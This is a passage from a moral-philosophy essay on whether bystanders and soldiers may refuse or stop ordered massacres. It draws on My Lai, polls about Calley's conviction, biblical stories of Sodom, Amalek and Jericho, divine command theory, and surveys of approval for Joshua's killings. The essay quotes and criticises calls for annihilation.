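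A duty to refuse can become a duty to intervene, depending on whether someone can stop the killing without much danger, whether they contributed to it, and whether anyone else can act. Thompson's smoke markers had guided the killers to the wounded, and although he was not to blame, this gave him a special reason to protect the others. At the bunker, nobody else was going to act. He surely had a duty to make his radio call, but stepping in front of the soldiers could have got him killed, so it was probably more than anyone could demand of him. Estlund goes further in the case of Nazi Germany. He thinks that soldiers who knew or should have known that Hitler's aggression was unjustified, and who had an acceptable alternative, should have refused to fight and done what they could to obstruct the war effort.

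A defender of military discipline will worry that soldiers who may threaten their own side will do so for bad reasons. A soldier who misreads a battle could shoot comrades who are defending themselves. That risk is a reason to require better evidence for using force than for refusing an order, since killing a comrade by mistake is worse than leaving the unit one man short, which is usually all that a mistaken refusal does. Thompson had watched the killing from the air for some time, had reported it, and could see that the people in the bunker were no threat.

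Someone may also act after the victims are dead, when the army might repeat the crime. Army commanders reported My Lai as a victory, and Thompson's medal citation praised him for saving children caught between the Viet Cong and advancing friendly forces. Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, heard about the massacre from friends who had. In March 1969 he wrote to the president, Pentagon officials and members of Congress. The army began a secret investigation, and Ridenhour went to the press because he feared that the cover-up was continuing.

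### What the public thought of Calley

Calley's conviction in March 1971 provoked a huge protest. Within weeks, the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman and his student Lee Lawrence, who later published as Lee Hamilton, surveyed about 990 American adults. One question, as worded in Time's *Malaise and My Lai*, asked what most people would do if ordered to shoot all the inhabitants of a village "suspected of aiding the enemy", including old men, women and children. The question combined an order with an accusation. The table also includes two polls from April 1971 that Digital History reproduces, and a later survey by Kelman and Hamilton.

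| Survey | People questioned | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Kelman and Lawrence, 1971 | About 990 adults nationwide | Two-thirds thought most people would shoot; half said they would themselves; opponents of the trial outnumbered supporters by more than 5 to 3 |
| Gallup, 1971 | 522 adults by telephone | 11% approved of the verdict; 70% thought Calley a scapegoat; 79% found the life sentence too harsh |
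| Harris, 1971 | 1,600 adults in person | 24% agreed with the verdict; 65% disagreed |
| Kelman and Hamilton, 1976 | Adults in the Boston area | Most approved of the trial and said they would refuse to shoot |

Most people who objected to the verdict did not defend the massacre. In Gallup's poll, 56% objected because others shared the responsibility, and only 15% because they thought no crime had occurred. In effect, many of them wanted more people on trial. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reports that two veterans in Oklahoma tried to surrender to the police, one of them saying that he too had shot up villages under orders.

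In *Crimes of Obedience*, a review of Kelman and Hamilton's book, Isenman (1990) describes the difference between the 1971 and 1976 survey results as a shift in attitudes. The difference may partly reflect who took part, since the second survey covered only one metropolitan area. Isenman also doubts that Kelman and Hamilton's ideal citizen, who questions any official policy she finds morally objectionable, would make a suitable soldier.

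Kelman and Hamilton blamed massacres partly on "authorization". People who accept an order as legitimate feel they have no choice, and so do not feel responsible for the result. In their surveys, more educated people were less likely to say they would shoot civilians if ordered to. Tyler describes three groups of respondents. Some thought they and most other people would shoot, and stressed the duty to obey. Others thought nearly everyone would refuse, because nothing could justify killing civilians. A third group thought most people would shoot but that they themselves could not bear to, citing revulsion rather than principle.

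These answers don't show what people would do. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. Almost two-thirds of participants continued to the end despite his screams, and many were visibly distressed. Tyler infers that people's values may not govern what they do under orders. He also notes that Kelman and Hamilton's theory explained very little of the variation in their respondents' views.

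Later research suggests that people judge soldiers partly by their cause. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked 750 Americans to read about a war between two imaginary countries. Sagan told Stanford News (2019) that Americans morally excuse any soldiers whose side they believe to be just. If he is right, a planner who persuades people that his victims are guilty also protects his soldiers from condemnation. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019) recommends repeating the survey before drawing broad conclusions from it. Duck of Minerva's *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (2019) disputes Sagan and Valentino's earlier findings about public opinion on bombing Iran.

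Soldiers' own answers are more encouraging. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts polled 818 active-duty American service members in 2025, and 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even against orders (UMass Amherst, 2025). Without prompting, 26% named harming civilians as something they would refuse to do (Asia Times, *When US troops refuse illegal commands*, 2025). One wrote that an order would be obviously unlawful if it involved "targeting people based on identity, or punishing others without legal process". The planner's order fits that description, but the soldier was answering a questionnaire, without the pressure of a real order.

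## What if the order is said to come from God?

A government can be wrong about who took part in a raid, and its soldiers can sometimes see the mistake. Someone who believes that God gave the order cannot object on that ground, since God knows what every person has done and needs no higher court. If anybody could justly condemn a whole population, God could, so a planner can appeal to no stronger authority. The Hebrew Bible, which Christians read as the Old Testament, includes commands to destroy whole peoples, as well as the story of a man who argued with God over the destruction of a city.

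### Abraham and Sodom

In Genesis 18, God tells Abraham, the ancestor of the Israelites, about a great outcry against the city of Sodom, and says he will go and see whether its people are as bad as he has heard. Abraham asks whether God will sweep away the righteous with the wicked, and whether he would spare the city for the sake of fifty righteous people. God agrees to spare it for fifty, and agrees again each time Abraham lowers the number, to 45, 40, 30, 20 and finally ten. Abraham then goes home. God destroys Sodom after angels have led out Abraham's nephew Lot, Lot's wife and two of their daughters.

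Abraham does not deny that the city is wicked. He objects to killing the righteous with the wicked, and concludes that God should spare everyone. Fruchter, writing in the Jewish journal *The Lehrhaus*, calls this step a "sly equivocation". God can remove the righteous first, as he does with Lot, after which the argument protects no one else. The argument works better against a human planner, whose soldiers usually cannot tell who is righteous and so can spare the innocent only by sparing the whole city.

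Commentators disagree about why Abraham stops at ten. Rashi, an eleventh-century French rabbi, thought that Abraham wanted ten righteous people for each of the five cities in the district, and that he did not try eight because Noah's family of eight had not been enough to save the world from the Flood. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Sedom's Verdict*, a lecture from an Israeli religious college, counts nine people in Lot's family and adds God as the tenth. Enter the Bible, a Christian website, treats ten as a critical mass, below which a city has too few good people to turn it around. These explanations concern what it would take to save the wicked. If it is unjust to kill the righteous with the wicked, one innocent person is enough to make the killing unjust. In the imaginary town, where 700 of the 1,000 inhabitants took no part in the raid, Abraham could have stopped after his first request.

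Ramban, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, held that God already knew there was nobody righteous in Sodom. In his essay *Challenging God*, published on Sefaria, the former British chief rabbi Jonathan Sacks says he thinks God invited Abraham to object anyway because even a correct verdict is unjust if nobody has spoken for the accused. He cites a Talmudic rule that a court must dismiss a capital case if all the judges vote to convict, because nobody has argued for the defence. If he is right, a bystander who is sure that the victims are guilty must still demand a hearing for them.

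The rabbis also argued that Sodom deserved punishment. In one midrash, a rabbinic story that fills in a biblical passage, a girl in Sodom gives flour to a starving friend, and the people burn her for it. God says that even if he wished to be silent, her fate would not let him. Fruchter points out that mercy towards the accused can come at the victim's expense. This is a good reason to punish the people who burned the girl, but if God had destroyed the whole city a week earlier, she would have died too.

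Abraham had rescued the people of Sodom before he argued for them. In Genesis 14, foreign kings sack the city and carry off its inhabitants, including Lot. Abraham pursues the kings with 318 men for Lot's sake, but he brings back all the captives. He does this even though the narrator has already described the men of Sodom as wicked.

### Noah, Moses and Jonah

When God tells Noah that he is about to destroy the world in a flood, Noah builds the ark without protest. Sefaria's *Sodom and Abraham*, a study sheet, notes that the rabbis compared Abraham favourably with Noah. The Zohar, the central work of Jewish mysticism, blames Noah for not praying for his generation. Other writers defend him. In rabbinic legend he spent 120 years preparing the ark so that his neighbours would ask about it and repent, and the second letter of Peter, in the New Testament, calls him a preacher of righteousness.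 If Noah did warn them, he did more for the intended victims than Abraham, who never sent word to Sodom.

While Moses is on Mount Sinai, the Israelites make a golden calf and worship it. God asks Moses to let him alone so that he can destroy them and make a great nation out of Moses instead. Moses refuses, and in the Talmud Rabbi Abbahu compares him to a man who grabs another by his coat. Like Diodotus, Moses appeals to the planner's own interests rather than claiming that the people are innocent. He argues that the Egyptians will say God freed the Israelites only to kill them, and that God will have broken his promise to their ancestors. God relents. Moses later asks God to blot him out too if he will not forgive them. The Zohar ranks Moses above Abraham for this, because Abraham had asked for justice towards the righteous and Moses asked for mercy towards the guilty.

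Between these two pleas, however, Moses tells the Levites to go through the camp with swords, and they kill about 3,000 people. He says the order comes from God, although Exodus records no such instruction. Rashi and Ramban tried to explain where the order came from. In *Tanna Devei Eliyahu*, an early medieval collection, the author swears that God never said it and that Moses had reasoned it out himself. So a devout reader could doubt that God had ordered a killing even when Moses said so.

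In the Book of Jonah, God sends Jonah to Nineveh, a great Assyrian city, to announce that its wickedness has doomed it. Jonah runs away by sea, but after a storm and three days inside a fish, he delivers the message. The people repent and God spares them, which makes Jonah so angry that he says he would rather die. He explains that he fled because he knew God was merciful, so a warning might save the city.

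Commentators have looked for a better motive than spite. Rashi thought Jonah feared that Nineveh's quick repentance would make the stubborn Israelites look worse. Augustine thought Jonah represented the Israelites who begrudged other nations their salvation, a reading that later Christians often used against Jews. Abarbanel, a fifteenth-century Portuguese commentator, thought Jonah foresaw that Assyria would one day destroy the kingdom of Israel, as it did in about 722 BC. This is the best defence of Jonah because it concerns future victims instead of past sins, but it is a reason to resist an Assyrian army when it marches, not a reason to let a city die. God answers Jonah by asking whether he should not pity a city of more than 120,000 people who cannot tell their right hand from their left. Rashi took these people to be children, a group nobody had mentioned in the argument over Sodom.

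### Why Abraham did not plead for Isaac

In Genesis 22, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham sets out the next morning without protest. An angel stops him as he raises the knife. Abraham had more reason to object than at Sodom, because nobody had accused Isaac of anything. The lecture from Yeshivat Har Etzion notes that the commentators it surveys on Sodom do not explain his silence about Isaac, but other writers have tried.

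In one midrash, Abraham tells God after the binding of Isaac that he could have objected, because God had promised him descendants through Isaac, but that he suppressed his pity and said nothing. The New Testament letter to the Hebrews says Abraham believed that God could raise Isaac from the dead. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard noted in *Fear and Trembling* (1843) that Abraham prayed for Sodom but never for himself. That makes his silence selfless only if Isaac's death would be a loss to Abraham alone. The biblical scholar Jon Levenson likens the conversation about Sodom to a trial, where guilt matters, and treats the binding of Isaac as a sacrifice, where people offer what is most precious to them. This distinction explains the story well, but not why Isaac should have any less claim to his life at an altar than in a court.

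None of these answers would help a bystander who met Abraham. The bystander has heard no voice and received no promise, and Kierkegaard held that Abraham could not make anyone understand his actions. Kierkegaard imagined a man who hears a sermon praising Abraham and goes home to kill his son. The preacher who gave the sermon then rushes over and denounces the man as a murderer. Kierkegaard wanted to expose the preacher's inconsistency, but the preacher is surely right to intervene.

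### The Canaanites and Amalek

God destroys Sodom himself, but in Deuteronomy 20 he tells the Israelites to do the killing. They must offer peace to distant cities. If such a city fights and loses, they are to kill its men and take the women and children captive. In the cities of the land that God has promised them, they are to "save alive nothing that breathes", so that the inhabitants cannot teach the Israelites their religious practices. According to Deuteronomy 9, God is also driving these nations out for their wickedness. Cleon's case against Mytilene similarly combined danger with deserved punishment, but the danger here is that the Israelites will copy their neighbours.

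In 1 Samuel 15, the prophet Samuel tells King Saul in God's name to kill the Amalekites, "both man and woman, infant and suckling", because their ancestors attacked the Israelites on their way out of Egypt. The attack happened generations earlier and nobody alive had taken part in it, so the order depends on guilt passing to descendants. Saul first warns the Kenites, who live among the Amalekites and had once been kind to Israel, to leave. He then kills the Amalekites but spares their king and the best animals, and God rejects him as king for his disobedience.

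The rabbis of the Talmud imagined Saul objecting to the order. If the adults had sinned, he asked, what had the children done? A voice from heaven told him not to be too righteous. Saul's objection is close to Abraham's argument, but here the rabbis rejected it. They added that when Saul later ordered the massacre of the priests of Nob, a voice told him not to be too wicked. The passage is evidence that the Jewish tradition did not always side with those who protest.

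Later authorities limited the commands in practice. One rabbi in the Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, held that the Assyrian king Sennacherib had mixed the nations so thoroughly that nobody could identify them any more. Maimonides listed the destruction of the seven Canaanite nations as a duty but added that their memory had perished. In *Love Thy Neighbor*, an essay attacking biblical morality, Hartung (1995) quotes Maimonides on the duty but leaves out that remark.

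Some people still apply the commands to people alive today. *Yes to transfer* (Hazkani and Sorek, 2025) quotes Yitzchak Ginsburgh, a rabbi popular with militant settlers. After Hamas massacred Israeli civilians in October 2023, he wrote that the people of Gaza had shown "Amalek-like features" and that the command required "total annihilation, not sifting". By sifting he meant checking who was innocent, which is what Abraham asked God to do.

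### Four claims that cannot all be true

Most mainstream biblical scholars think that these massacres did not happen as the Bible describes them. That does not remove the moral problem for someone who trusts what the Bible says about God, because the commands are still there. The problem comes from four claims:

1. God is perfectly good and never commands anything wrong.
2. In the texts, God commands the Israelites to kill whole peoples, children included.
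3. The texts are right about what God commanded.
4. Killing a whole people, children included, is always wrong.

Any three of these are consistent, but nobody can hold all four.

Few believers deny that God is good. Marcion, a second-century Christian whom the Church expelled, concluded that the God of the Hebrew Bible was a lesser being than the father of Jesus. The Jewish theologian David Blumenthal, in *Facing the Abusing God* (1993), thought that God is sometimes abusive and that worshippers should protest. On this view God's commands lose their moral authority, because if he may be abusing his power, people have a reason to fear him but not to believe that what he orders is right.

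Paul Copan and Matthew Flannagan, two Christian writers on ethics, deny that the texts contain a command to commit genocide. In *Yahweh Wars and the Canaanites*, Copan (2009) argued that the Canaanites who died were fighters and that killing them was just because Canaan was so corrupt. According to Moral Apologetics' summary, *Matt Flannagan and Paul Copan's Did God Really Command Genocide*, their later book denies that God told the Israelites to physically destroy an ethnic or religious group. Copan and Flannagan compare the language of total destruction with the boasts of other ancient kings, and with a sports fan's claim that his team slaughtered its opponents. In Joshua the Israelites leave no survivors, yet in Judges Canaanites still live throughout the land. The order to destroy them in Deuteronomy 7 comes just before a ban on marrying them, which would be pointless if they were all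 dead.

This is good evidence that the accounts of victory exaggerate, but weaker evidence about the orders. Deuteronomy 20 contrasts nearby cities with distant ones, where the women and children are spared. If they were also spared in the nearby cities, little of the contrast would remain. Even an order that meant only "drive them out" would be an order to expel a people by force, which is now a crime against humanity. In case the order did cover noncombatants, Copan also argues that the Old Testament story as a whole leads to the salvation of all nations.

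The philosopher Wes Morriston doubts that the texts are right. *Did God Command Canaanite Genocide*, a set of slides, sets out his 2009 argument. God is morally perfect, so he would not order one nation to exterminate another without a morally sufficient reason. Several Old Testament passages say he gave such orders. It is highly unlikely that he had a sufficient reason, so it is highly unlikely that everything the Old Testament says about God is true. The argument requires only that a good reason for such killing is very improbable, not that the killing is always wrong. The Evangelical Philosophical Society (2009) lists Morriston among the contributors to a symposium on the subject, along with Copan, Randal Rauser, who thinks genocide is always an atrocity, and Clay Jones, who thinks modern readers are shocked because they do not hate sin enough.

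Many Christians reply that if a reader can reject this passage on moral grounds, he can reject any passage he dislikes. But a reader who keeps every passage still has to decide what each one means. Flannagan told Bible Gateway that God speaks through a human author with the language and culture of his time, and that what God says through the text matters more than what the author said. Someone could accept this and still conclude that the author was mistaken about the Canaanites. Another reply is that humans should not expect to understand God's reasons. But then God might also have a hidden reason for the next massacre, and nobody could object to it.

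Other philosophers deny that such killing is always wrong. Richard Swinburne argues that because God gives people life, God has the right to end it and can ask someone else to do so. He suggests that God ordered the killing of the Canaanites to protect Israel's new religion from their influence, though he also thinks Christians may read such passages metaphorically, as some early theologians did. But if giving life is enough to justify the killing, the victims' guilt is irrelevant, and God could just as rightly order anyone's death.

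William Lane Craig adds that the Canaanite adults deserved judgment and that the children went to heaven, so he thinks the hardest question is whether God wronged the Israelite soldiers. Brownlee had similar worries about what killing does to killers. But if going to heaven makes death a benefit to a child, that is true of every child, and hardly anyone believes this makes killing children acceptable.

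Eleonore Stump's essay on Amalek offers a defence, which in philosophy of religion means an account that could be true for all anyone knows. She treats a people as developing morally over centuries, as a person does over a lifetime, and looks for God's reasons in the whole history of his dealings with Israel. This explains why God might give a people different commands at different stages. It is much harder to see how it could be fair to kill Amalekite infants for the sake of another people's moral education.

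Each position has a consequence for a bystander who hears that God has commanded a new mass killing:

| What he denies | Who denies it | What he should conclude about a new command |
|---|---|---|
| That God is perfectly good | Marcion, Blumenthal | Even a real command would not show that the killing was right |
| That the texts contain such a command | Copan and Flannagan, apart from Copan's fallback | The Bible offers no precedent for it |
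| That the texts are right | Morriston | People have wrongly attributed such commands to God before, and have probably done so again |
| That such killing is always wrong | Swinburne, Craig, Stump | The killing might be right, if God really commanded it |

### Does a command from God make killing right?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father over a labourer's death and is sure the gods approve. Socrates asks him whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Divine command theory is the view that acts are right or wrong because God commands or forbids them. Critics object that, on this view, a massacre would be right if God commanded it, and calling God good would mean little more than that he approves of himself. If God instead forbids murder because it is wrong, then it is wrong for some reason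 other than his command. A person may be able to understand that reason without revelation and use it to judge a supposed command.

The American philosopher Robert Adams modified the theory in 1973 to avoid the first of these results. He proposed that believers use "wrong" to mean "contrary to the commands of a loving God". He considered it unthinkable that God would command cruelty for its own sake, but held that if God did, disobeying him would not be wrong. In later work Adams explained goodness as resemblance to God and used commands only to explain obligation. This answers critics who ask why God's being loving should matter, because on this account love can be good before God has commanded anything.

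Morriston's harder objection is that a loving God might have a good reason for commanding something terrible, and on Adams's theory obeying would then be a duty. A defender can reply that a loving God would never have such a reason, but not if he also believes that God really ordered the killing of Amalekite infants. He has then accepted that a loving God can order this, so God's love rules out very little. For bystanders without that belief, Adams's theory provides a useful test, because an order to kill a population is strong evidence that a loving God did not give it.

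### Whose voice is it?

In a note in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant wrote that Abraham should have answered the voice commanding him to sacrifice his son, "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain". He added that Abraham could never be certain the voice was God's, even if it rang out from heaven. In an earlier book on religion, Kant made the same argument about an inquisitor who sentences a heretic to death. He wrote that it is certainly wrong to kill a man for his faith unless God has made known that he wills it, and that the inquisitor knows of any such revelation only through documents that other people wrote and interpreted.

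Maimonides took the opposite view. He thought that prophets have no doubts about what they hear, and that Abraham would never have raised the knife if he had been unsure. That may be true of prophets, but a bystander has only the prophet's word, so his position is much closer to the inquisitor's. Another objection is that people have been certain of false moral claims, including many who defended slavery. But Kant's argument depends only on which claim is more certain, and a bystander has far better grounds for thinking it wrong to shoot a four-year-old than for thinking that God has spoken to a particular general.

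Suppose a believer accepts that God has commanded three mass killings in history, and that 297 other leaders have falsely claimed such a command. If he knows nothing else about the next leader to make the claim, he should give it a 1% chance of being true. He might answer that even a 1% chance of opposing God is too much to risk. The stories of Abraham and Moses suggest otherwise, since both opposed God's plan directly and God punished neither for it. A God who wanted the town destroyed could also do it without soldiers, as he did at Sodom, so a ferryman who took the inhabitants across the river could hardly prevent it. If the command is false and the ferryman stays at home, he leaves 1,000 people to be murdered.

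### Joshua and General Lin

In the 1960s the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin tested how far respect for the Bible affects judgments of mass killing. His subjects were 1,066 Israeli schoolchildren aged eight to fourteen, in nine groups from different kinds of school. They read about Joshua's destruction of Canaanite cities, including Jericho, where the Israelites killed men and women, young and old. Tamarin asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly, and why. He gave another 168 children, at a school in Tel Aviv, a similar story about a General Lin in ancient China. In Mondoweiss' *A forgotten critic of Israeli society*, which draws on Tamarin's 1973 book, Lin's "war-god" has commanded him to kill the inhabitants of conquered cities. Hartung and Mondoweiss give the same results for Lin but different ones for Joshua:

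| Story | Children | Total approval | Partial approval or disapproval | Total disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua (Hartung) | 1,066 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| Joshua (Mondoweiss) | 1,066 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| General Lin (both) | 168 | 7% | 18% | 75% |

Tamarin also asked whether the Israeli army should treat a conquered Arab village as Joshua had treated Jericho. Hartung reports that nearly half of the children who fully approved of Joshua also fully approved of doing this, which would be a little under a third of the whole sample. Tel Aviv University dismissed Tamarin in 1969, partly because his research had damaged its relations with the education ministry.

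Far more children approved of Joshua than of General Lin, but Tamarin did not assign children to the two stories at random. The General Lin group came from a single school, and approval of Joshua varied greatly between schools. Among boys at one religious school, 95% fully approved of Joshua, compared with about a third of the children in two left-wing kibbutz groups. Even a third is well above the 7% who approved of General Lin, so differences between schools probably do not explain the whole gap.

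It is harder to say why the children judged the two versions differently. The change of name also replaced their own people with foreigners, their own God with a war-god, and a hero from their lessons with a stranger. Some may have approved because God gave the order, some out of loyalty, and some because they thought their teacher wanted that answer. To separate these motives, Tamarin would have needed further versions, such as one in which Joshua acts without a command. Not every child who disapproved objected to the killing, and one complained instead that Joshua should have kept the animals. The approving children Hartung quotes usually cite the promise of the land and the danger of adopting the inhabitants' ways. None of them said that the people of Jericho deserved to die for a crime.

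A later experiment isolated the effect of the command better by varying God's approval separately from everything else in the story. Brad Bushman and colleagues (2007), in *When God Sanctions Killing*, had students in Utah and Amsterdam read a violent story that ends in a war of revenge. They told some students that it came from the Bible and others that it came from an ancient scroll, and for some they added a sentence in which God approves of the violence. The students then chose how loud a noise to inflict on an opponent in a game. Those who had read of God's approval chose louder noises on average, and the effect was stronger among believers. Inflicting a loud noise is, however, very different from taking part in a massacre.

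### Asking adults about Jericho

In March 2025 Tamir Sorek, one of the two scholars who quoted Ginsburgh, asked 1,005 Jewish Israelis whether the army, when it conquers an enemy city, should act as the Israelites did at Jericho and kill all the inhabitants. Hazkani and Sorek report that 47% of all respondents and 31% of secular respondents agreed. They also report that 65% believed in a modern Amalek, and that 93% of them thought the command to erase its memory still applied.

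Sheffer, Yakter and Shomer (2025), in *That alarming poll showing 82% of Israelis back Gazans' expulsion*, think the survey exaggerated such views. In the raw data, they found too many young people and right-wing voters in the sample. They also found some answers implausible, such as 30% of those who had voted for the left-leaning Labor Party supporting the killing of everyone in a captured city. The survey had no "don't know" option, which pushes people without an opinion into choosing a side. Scheindlin (2025), in *A grim poll showed most Jewish Israelis support expelling Gazans*, also saw the data and found the sample about as good as those of most Israeli polls. She considers it legitimate to make people choose.

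Her own account gives a stronger reason to doubt the 47% than the sampling does. The same respondents also answered a question that did not mention Joshua, about how the army should behave in cities it conquers. Only 18% chose "no moral constraints", and about 55% chose one of the two answers most protective of civilians. So at least 29% of the sample agreed that the army should kill everyone, as at Jericho, but did not choose "no moral constraints". Some of them may have been expressing loyalty to the Bible more than a view about war, or just agreeing with the statement in front of them. Without a General Lin version, nobody can tell how much Joshua's name raised the figure.

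*The Bible, the Holocaust, and eliminatory stands among Israelis* (2025) reports that seeing the Bible as central to one's identity was the strongest predictor in its survey of support for expelling or killing Palestinians. It also found that people who named the Holocaust as a defining event in Jewish history were less likely to support these actions. These are correlations, and a person who already wants a harsh war may turn to the Book of Joshua for support.

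Belief in God can also make people think better of their enemies. LSE's *Muslim Palestinians and Jewish Israelis think the other's belief in God makes them more benevolent* describes a study in which religious Israeli Jews and Palestinian Muslims each thought that the other side's God encouraged kindness towards their own group. This surprised the researchers because people so often describe the conflict as religious.
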